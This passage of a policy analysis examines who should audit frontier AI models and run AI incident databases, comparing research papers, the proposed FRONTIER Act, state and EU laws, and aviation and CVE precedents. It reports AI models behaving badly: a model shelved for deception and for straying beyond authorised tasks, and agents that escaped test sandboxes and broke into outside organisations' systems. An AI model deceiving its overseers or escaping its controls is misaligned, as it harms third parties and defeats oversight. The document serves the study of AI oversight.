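| Potential for externalities | How badly outsiders could be hurt | Ratings in a national risk register |
| Verification costs | How hard it is to check a company's claims | How invasive the audit is |
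| Information sensitivity | How much harm a leak could do | Government secrecy classifications |

The study also measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten firms with equal shares score 1,000. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 1,500, and five AI developers with equal shares would score 2,000. Concentration matters because a public body can audit a handful of companies itself, even if it works slowly, but could not test every new radio device.

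Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and concentration were both high. In nuclear cybersecurity, they judge the evidence themselves but collect it jointly with plant staff. Private firms do most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, where the potential harm is lower and the checks are easier.

Some of the study's measures are crude or inconsistent. Stein and colleagues gauged public concern by counting Google News results, and one of their tables leaves verification costs and sensitivity out of its definition of criticality. A bigger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works, but assumed that a regime works when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Aviation is among the regimes with the most public involvement, yet the US regulator left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's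 employees. The study is therefore better evidence of what governments do than of what they should do.

From these cases the researchers derived three steps for assigning an audit:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body should do it or appoint someone who will. A company may choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. Private firms are a good choice when there are many similar audits and none needs secret information.
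3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers: a public body, a private auditor that the government appoints, one that the company selects, or the company's own staff.

For AI, who should run a test depends largely on the access it needs. Black-box tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, white-box tests also examine its internal workings, and grey-box tests fall in between. Stein and colleagues would involve public bodies directly in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They would leave governance audits, most security audits and standard black-box benchmarks to private firms, which the government would accredit and punish for poor work.

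They also expect the division of work to change. In several of the industries they studied, including aviation and health care, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote clearer guidelines and gradually let private auditors do more. An AI test could likewise start in a public laboratory and move to private firms once its method is settled.

### How many public staff?

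Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this work. They scaled the number of auditing staff in comparable regimes to an American generative AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. With this method, the estimate would double if revenue doubled, even if developers released no more models. They call the result a rough first estimate.

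Counting the tasks gives a similar answer. If each threat needs up to a dozen auditors, and separate teams cover three threats at each of five developers, the government would need up to 180 people. Sharing teams between developers would reduce that number, but one team couldn't cover two developers that released models in the same month.

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, which is not far from this range, but the American centre, CAISI, is much smaller. A body that tests complex products itself needs mostly specialists, so hiring administrators would not close the gap. At the US Food and Drug Administration, specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams.

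### The case for private auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose an auditing system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts, or change their methods as fast as developers change their models. They also don't want the institution that regulates AI to do all the auditing, because that would concentrate power over oversight. White House pressure on CAISI in 2026 supports their concern about concentrated power.

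Under this plan the government would accredit auditors, set minimum standards for their independence and competence, and penalise negligent or misleading audits. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would inspect the auditors' work. It could pay more than a government agency, and many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, with more access and effort at each.

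| Level | Access and duration | Rough cost | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, usually for a few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 | One evaluation organisation or small team |
| 2 | Grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Accredited organisations under stricter independence rules |
| 3 | White-box access to all models, for years | Several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer |
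| 4 | Continuous checks that could expose deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. Finding enough qualified auditors would probably be harder than paying for them. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years could pay for a $5 million audit every year with 0.15% of that sum.

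The paper's most useful argument is that auditors should examine the whole company. A developer's best-known model may pass every test while employees use a riskier one internally. The company may loosen a filter the week after the test, or secure its public website but leave the model's files easy to steal. A government laboratory that tested only the models sent to it would miss these problems, however good its tests were.

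Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work under this plan. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, though the contributors also know the practical problems better than most people.

### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers recommend that private firms do routine audits, that governments oversee those firms, and that auditors get far more access than they have now. Robert Trager, a researcher at Oxford, contributed to both, although not every contributor to the second paper endorsed everything in it.

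Stein et al. and Brundage et al. disagree about who should run sensitive tests. Suppose a test of whether a model can help design a dangerous virus requires grey-box access. Stein et al. would give the test to a public body or to an auditor it appoints. Brundage et al. would let an accredited private auditor run it at level 2, and would allow private auditors white-box access at level 3. They think government involvement becomes necessary only at level 4.

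The papers disagree because they weigh independence against speed differently. Stein and colleagues accept a slower public body because there are few developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues think models change too quickly for most governments to keep up. Neither paper presents evidence that the auditor it recommends catches more dangers.

Because there are few developers, private auditors are also less independent, which strengthens the case for public testing. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. To bring each developer's share below 15%, it would need to get more than a quarter of its income from other work. They suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit,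 but that would not make the auditor less dependent on its clients.

Some governments are better able to keep up than others. UK AISI has found weaknesses that developers then fixed, so a country with a laboratory like that has little reason to give its most sensitive tests to a company's contractor. But if a country has only an understaffed office, it would gain little by giving those tests to that office.

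A private specialist whom the government chooses and pays would satisfy much of what both papers recommend. Brundage and colleagues want the tester to work outside government, and Stein and colleagues want someone other than the developer to choose the tester. Stein and colleagues also warn that public tendering is slow and that many publicly appointed auditors consult for the industries they audit, which can create conflicts of interest.

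### Public-interest institutions and a national laboratory

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) divide the work differently in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Earlier that month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund to regulate themselves under government supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the general idea but want to keep industry money away from the most important decisions.

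One proposal would separate three jobs. Neutral funders would pay for the standards that define a "safe" or "tested" model. AI companies would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. The proposal's example pairs RAND, a research organisation with decades of classified work, with the Center for Democracy and Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

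This division addresses a danger that the other two papers discuss less. A developer that helped pay for the standards could weaken every later test, even if the testers were honest. Paying for tools is less risky if someone else can inspect them. The proposal also combines each company's funding and model access in a commitment lasting several years, so that the company cannot quietly withdraw either.

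Nguyen and colleagues would let a small group with security clearance use intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but would not let that group write the tests. The body would publish ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify only the most dangerous details. Settling these rules in advance is sensible, because the United States announced its classified tests in 2026 without saying what the public would eventually learn. But RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology would still have to hire from the same few experts as everyone else, and Nguyen and colleagues do not estimate how many experts the two organizations would need.

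A national AI laboratory could make hiring easier. The government would own the secure building, the computers and the test records, and would pay a university or non-profit to run the laboratory, much as the US Department of Energy does at most of its laboratories. The contractor could pay more than civil service salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances. If the contractor performed badly, the government could replace it without losing the equipment.

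Such a laboratory would suit the white-box tests that Stein and colleagues consider most critical, but not routine benchmarks, which don't need a guarded building. It also would not be independent of the government, which would fund all its work and might want to use the models it tested. A duty to publish would matter as much there as it would have at CAISI in 2026.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

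The FRONTIER Act follows Brundage and colleagues more closely than it follows Stein and colleagues. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill had five original cosponsors from both parties. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) explains that the bill takes up part of the broader Great American AI Act.

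Only a "very large frontier developer" would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). The text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines this as a developer that, over the previous three years and counting affiliated companies, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain how their methods will keep pace with new models.

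An IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The IVO's work would include models that a developer uses only internally, which addresses one of the gaps that Brundage and colleagues worry about.

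The bill treats risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a verifier could approve the model. A private firm can estimate the chance of such damage, but whether the public should accept that risk is a political decision. The Under Secretary could improve the bill by setting limits on particular risks and asking IVOs to check only whether developers stay within them.

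Each IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO another seven to say whether the fixes are adequate. If the IVO concluded that new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, it would have to send a new report within seven days. These updates matter because METR's measure of AI ability doubles more than once in six months at its recent pace.

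After an IVO made its 72-hour referral of an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the model's development or use. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

A developer that refused an IVO access could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. The maximum for one violation over a year is $365 million, or about a fifth of average annual revenue for a company just above the $5 billion threshold. A much larger company might be able to afford the penalty.

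The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. This is a useful check on the Commerce Department, which would license IVOs while also promoting the industry they examine. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. The bill doesn't require these assessments, so a government that didn't want to find problems could choose not to order any.

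The bill has two more serious weaknesses. Developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the government first licenses one that can take on the work, so they would never have to hire one if the government licensed nobody. The bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence of it. A careless verifier could lose its licence but would not have to compensate victims.

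Some protection from liability is reasonable, but Brundage and colleagues recommend narrower protection than the bill offers. Theirs depends on auditors following good practice and still leaves someone liable for the harm. Capping liability for negligence would come closer to their recommendation.

### States and the European AI Office

California considered a similar approach before Congress did. SB 813, a failed bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. The original version would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage, whereas the FRONTIER Act protects the verifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection from liability in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off, because developers would have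 less reason to prevent harm.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, while Connecticut has chosen a pilot. The FRONTIER Act could limit both. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the state frontier-safety statutes the bill targets. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing, verification or incident reporting. Connecticut's pilot would be safest from the bill if it were voluntary for developers, since it would then impose no duty on them.

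Uniform rules would spare developers from hiring a different verifier in every state. But if the ban on state rules took effect immediately, the country could go well over a year without state or federal verification, because the government would first have to write regulations and license an IVO. Congress could avoid this by letting state rules stand until the federal system is running.

Under the EU's AI Act, the regulator, the European AI Office, can require access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, in six lots. Several covered particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. METR, a non-profit, has a small contract with the office for this kind of work.

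Under this arrangement, the developer neither chooses nor pays the expert, who therefore fits what Stein and colleagues call a publicly appointed auditor. Separate lots also let a small specialist bid for the work it knows, and the office does not have to depend on one supplier. But the budget is modest. Six equal lots would be worth €1.5 million each, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single level 2 audit costs $1 million or more. The office could buy tests and advice, but not regular audits of every leading developer.

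### What a non-profit reviewer could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a non-profit can learn without legal power. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then supplied a revised version, and METR reviewed that too and published an account of how its review had changed. In May it did the same for Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated research. Publishing both versions lets readers see whether a company's revisions have softened the reviewer's judgement.

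The October review was less reassuring. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

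After seeing confidential examples that were left out of the public report, METR came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Outsiders who read only that report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

METR said it could not establish that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Its conclusion may also become outdated quickly. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks ability, each more capable model needs a new review. The October review covered only the section on misalignment, so readers can't use it to judge whether Anthropic's separate analysis of chemical and biological weapons was sound. METR saw the confidential material because Anthropic agreed to share it.

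A reviewer that works with several developers can also compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a one-month pilot on the dangers of AI agents inside their own companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. An ordinary reader cannot know this about a company's own report. Any reviewer of a risk case could make the same statement with almost no extra work.

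### What internal testing can do

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

This is good evidence that internal testers can stop a release even when it costs their employer money. They can also see every version of a model during training without negotiating for access. No outside evaluator can match that, so the system should keep internal testing and require outsiders to check it.

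But one cancelled release does not show how often internal testing fails. If OpenAI had released a different model with similar problems, the public might never have known that the company's tests had found them. OpenAI also wrote the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and could lower it for the next model. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. An outside auditor with the test results for both models could tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra had improved or the standard had changed.

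### One imagined release

Suppose an American developer finishes training a model that it hopes to release in eight weeks. The developer knows the model could help someone design a dangerous virus, but believes its filters will stop this. It has written a risk case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough to release.

| Task | Who should do it | Who chooses the provider |
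|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | A public laboratory, with outside specialists if needed | The government |
| Security audit | A private security firm | The regulator, from an accredited list |
| Benchmark run | Two competing private firms | The regulator, from an accredited list |
| Review of the risk case | A non-profit or an IVO, for two or three years | The regulator |

The public laboratory tests the model with its filters off and has some access to its internal workings. All four parts of criticality favor a public body here. An outbreak could kill people anywhere, the risk is poorly understood, no standard test exists, and the detailed results could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues would object that the laboratory may not have enough biologists. If so, it can hire a specialist non-profit, as long as it writes the contract and pays for the work.

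The security audit checks whether anyone could steal the model's files or tamper with them. Private firms have done similar work for banks and software companies for years, so both papers recommend using them. But a list of the developer's weakest defences would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so the staff who work on that part need security clearance.

The benchmarks are standard questions that software can put to the model through an ordinary connection. They involve few secrets and are easy to repeat, so they are the work best suited to a competitive market. Two firms run some of the same questions, and a large difference between their scores leads to a recheck. The developer must agree not to keep the questions or train on them. The firms also add distinctive text to the test set so that they can later check whether a model was trained on it.

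The reviewer of the risk case needs the results of all the other work. Stein and colleagues would let a private body do an ordinary governance audit, but this review draws on sensitive findings, so the developer should not choose the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole assessment. A government laboratory could also fill this role, but it would be judging an argument that depends heavily on its own tests.

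In the fifth week, the public laboratory reports that the model gives useful help with the virus when its filters are off. That alone need not stop the release, because the developer expected it and relies on the filters. The security firm finds that 40 employees could copy the model's files unnoticed, which many software companies would treat as an ordinary weakness to fix within a few months. The reviewer sees both results and recognises that a thief could run the model without its filters, so the risk case fails until the developer restricts access to the files.

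The developer does this in a week, but it also loosens one filter because customers have complained that it blocks harmless questions. The benchmark firms repeat their tests overnight. The public laboratory needs three more days to check whether the looser filter still stops requests about viruses. Without a rule requiring the developer to report such changes, the reviewer would have approved a version of the model that the developer had already changed.

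If the reviewer still objected in the eighth week, the developer could release the model anyway under the voluntary system that the United States had in 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could report the deficiency to the government, but the Secretary of Commerce could block the release only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Regulators often also need a milder power, such as limiting the release to a few hundred vetted customers while the developer fixes the problem. This would cost the developer less than a ban and keep the model away from most people who might misuse it.

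## Who should run AI incident databases?

Tests before release can't find every danger, so overseers also need to learn from what goes wrong. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. No regulator discovered any of these breaches. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about them only because the companies chose to disclose them. The attack on Hugging Face is a partial exception, because Hugging Face announced it, though without knowing whose models were responsible.

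### From event to lesson

Before anyone can learn from an incident, someone has to detect it, report it, check the report, classify it, investigate it and share the results. Developers are usually best placed to detect incidents because they hold the logs. Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had got into an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the runs affected three organisations, and that the two Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. A law can help with detection by requiring developers to keep their logs and search them regularly.

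Companies may hesitate to report an AI incident because they fear lawsuits, an official investigation or a delayed release, and employees may hesitate because they fear losing their jobs. Confidentiality makes both more willing to report. But the company with the worst incident has the most to lose, so some companies will report only if the law requires it.

Whoever receives an incident report has to check it and classify the event it describes. A non-profit can usually check it only against press coverage and the company's statements, whereas an official with legal powers could ask for the company's logs. The categories also need stable definitions, or nobody can compare one year's count with the next.

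Legal power matters most during the investigation. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they could look at only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

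The lesson then has to reach the people who can use it, including the victims and rival developers. This depends on companies trusting that their secrets won't be disclosed and readers trusting that nobody has softened the published version.

### What exists in late 2026

Most of the public record of AI incidents comes from the news. The AI Incident Database belongs to a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit an incident, usually with links to press reports, and editors decide whether to add it. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and sort news articles. Its entry on the Claude breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary and an explanation of the event's label. This approach is cheap and fast, but it misses incidents that journalists don't report.

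Developers also share information privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that large AI companies fund, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. California also runs a confidential channel. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page from the state's Office of Emergency Services, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the office.

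| Record | Operator | Funder | Source of reports | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Grants and donations | Public submissions, mostly based on news | About 1,600 numbered incidents |
| OECD monitor | OECD | Governments and a foundation | News articles | Thousands of incidents |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | UK AISI | Users' posts on X | More than 300 cases in July 2026 alone |
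| Frontier Model Forum exchange | The Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Not public |
| California's portal | Office of Emergency Services | The state | Developers and the public | Not public |

AI incident databases can't be compared by size, because a single case can be either an attack on a company or a user's complaint that an assistant didn't follow instructions.

### Who learned of the 2026 breaches, and when

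OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack in late August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes two internal warnings that did not stop the tests. Together with Anthropic's account, these sources give a fairly full sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Agents were going online without permission | Its own observation |
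| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Suspicious activity in a test | A monitoring tool |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems | Its own security team |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face had been attacked | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Its models had breached three organisations, the first in April | A search of its own records |
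| 27 July | Two of the three organisations | Claude had been in their systems | Anthropic |
| 30 July | The public | The three Claude breaches | Anthropic |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI had missed warnings, and its agents had reached other outside accounts | OpenAI |

*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. A database that took reports only from developers would therefore have recorded this attack late. But the victims in Anthropic's case could not have reported anything, because they did not know they had been affected.

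Anthropic began its search on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. If OpenAI had only told a government office confidentially, Anthropic might not have looked, and its victims might still not know. This is the best evidence from the summer for quickly publishing at least an outline of an incident.

Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete. Mission Local notes that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Prosecutors can demand records once an incident is known, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August. But subpoenas are slow, and they make companies more careful about what they write down.

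### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty covering the most capable general-purpose models, and the FRONTIER Act would create a nationwide duty in the United States.

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | What others can read |
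|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | An anonymised yearly report, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | An anonymised yearly report, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No general duty to publish |
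| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | None in the bill's summary | No publication of incident reports in the bill's summary |

Both state laws also give a developer 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report can be very short. SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Neither state's reporting section requires the developer to tell the organisation its model harmed.

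Both states exempt the reports from public records laws. In both, the office must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public, so a victim like Hugging Face could report an attack before the developer knew about it and have no right to a response.

New York's law also has stronger features. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges the office's running costs to large developers, so the office depends less on the state's yearly budget. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, adds that the office may write rules requiring more information after an incident. But the fines for not reporting, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

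The EU has separate incident-reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only high-risk systems. For these, Latham & Watkins list the outcomes that count as serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. An amendment in July 2026 delayed the duties on high-risk systems, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, so frontier developers mainly need to watch the duty on general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice gives them between two and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face attack may have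 been such a breach, but any report would have been confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

In California, OpenAI apparently had no duty to report the attack. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require at least a bodily injury, or a catastrophe, to have occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

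KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler reason, which is that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is probably too broad, because the law excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena consider the catastrophe condition the hardest to meet. That condition is also circular, because a developer would have to know how much risk an incident revealed before it had to file the report that might help others assess that risk.

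New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its definition is the same. The FRONTIER Act would do better. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, its definition includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any theft of a model's files, whether or not anyone is hurt. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. But because the bill would override the states' reporting rules, a weak federal office could leave the country with less reporting than it has now.

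Opinion in California has moved toward stricter AI rules since the summer. OpenAI's leaders opposed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but after the attack the company asked the state to toughen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting. The recommendations would still need legislation.

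### How aviation persuaded people to report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and still has the same structure. The FAA provides most of the money, NASA manages the system, and a contractor employs the analysts, many of whom have been pilots or air traffic controllers.

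A pilot, controller or mechanic who sends in a report puts their name and contact details on a separate strip, so the analysts can call for more detail. The analysts then remove anything that could identify the reporter and send back the strip with a date stamp. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who can produce the strip. The pilot must have filed within ten days, the violation must not have been deliberate, and the FAA must not have found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes on those reports with the names attached.

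People have sent in more than two million reports, and NASA has never revealed who sent one. When the analysts see a hazard such as a confusing runway sign, they alert whoever can fix it. They also publish anonymised reports in a searchable database. The system can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes instead, and it has legal power to obtain evidence but can't punish anyone.

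In New York, by contrast, the office that receives incident reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, who brings the cases for fines, so a developer's lawyers will review every draft report with the risk of a fine in mind.

Two differences between the industries limit how much an AI incident database can copy from aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, repair or direct aircraft in the United States, so a report without a name is hard to trace. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so their rivals could often guess which one an anonymous report described. Confidentiality would therefore protect an individual engineer better than it protects the company. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, so they have a strong reason to be careful even if they escape a fine. A developer whose model harms a stranger doesn't share that danger, so it should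 get less protection than a pilot. It could be exempt from fines for an honest mistake that it reports promptly, while victims keep their right to sue.

### How one contract nearly stopped the CVE catalogue

CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a catalogue that gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a hospital in Canada and a security firm in Japan can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, has operated the catalogue since 1999. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, funds it. Hundreds of approved organisations, mostly software companies, assign numbers to flaws in their own products, so a small central staff can cover a large industry.

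On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months just before it was due to lapse, and later blamed contract administration, not a shortage of money. If the contract had lapsed, security teams around the world would have lost a service that few of them paid for.

The scare led to several attempts to spread the risk. Some board members announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to free the catalogue from dependence on a single government. The EU opened its own vulnerability database that May. In September 2025 CISA argued that the catalogue should remain a public good under government leadership. The catalogue has kept running since the extension ended in March 2026.

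Direct government operation has not guaranteed continuity. NIST runs a companion database that adds severity ratings to CVE entries. It cut back this work sharply in February 2024, and thousands of new flaws went without ratings.

AI incidents have no shared numbering system. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor have separate entries for the Hugging Face attack, so a researcher who combined the two could count it twice. A shared system would cost very little. But software companies list flaws in their products partly because customers need to know which fixes to install. AI incidents often have no fix, so developers will have less reason to number their own failures unless the law requires it.

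### Fines, confidentiality and candour

Suppose making an incident public would cost a developer $50 million in lawsuits and delays. If the developer hides the incident and someone exposes it 90 days later, it pays the $50 million anyway, plus a fine. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, while the FRONTIER Act's would be $1 million a day, or $90 million. Suppose also that a confidential report would cost the developer only $5 million. The table shows how likely exposure has to be before reporting is cheaper than hiding.

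| Maximum fine after 90 days | If the report becomes public | If the report stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (RAISE Act) | 98% | 10% |
| $90 million (FRONTIER Act) | 36% | 4% |

The $50 million and $5 million figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever confidentiality makes reporting much cheaper. In this example, confidentiality encourages honest reporting more than a fine 90 times as large. Confidentiality and larger fines work best together, but both depend on some chance that unreported incidents will be exposed, so victims, employees and journalists also need somewhere to report.

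A regulator that runs the database can impose those fines, but companies will tell it as little as the law allows. It may also lack the skill to use the reports it gets. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, plans for earthquakes and wildfires. Arnold and Llerena also warn that reports are of little use if they stay in a state agency with limited authority. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53.

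An industry club gets more detail, because its members understand the technology and have secrets of their own to protect. Its weakness, which United's pilots exposed in 1974, is that it warns only its members. Hugging Face, Anthropic's three victims and the owner of the German website would all have been outside the club.

A non-profit publishes freely and can criticise anyone, but it mostly has access to the same information as the press. The AI Incident Database could not have listed the Claude breaches before 30 July, and more funding would not have changed that.

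### A confidential channel and a public record

These weaknesses differ enough that combining the approaches could cover most of them. Developers would have to report incidents to a confidential channel, and a separate public record would describe the lessons.

The duty to report should cover near misses as well as harm. OpenAI's team saw a warning in May, some weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and no American law requires companies to report such a warning. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on whether an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field, or reveals a security failure. They would let companies file routine reports periodically and send only a brief notice during an emergency. They also warn that companies will assess less if the duty applies only to what a risk assessment finds and nothing sets a minimum for the assessment.

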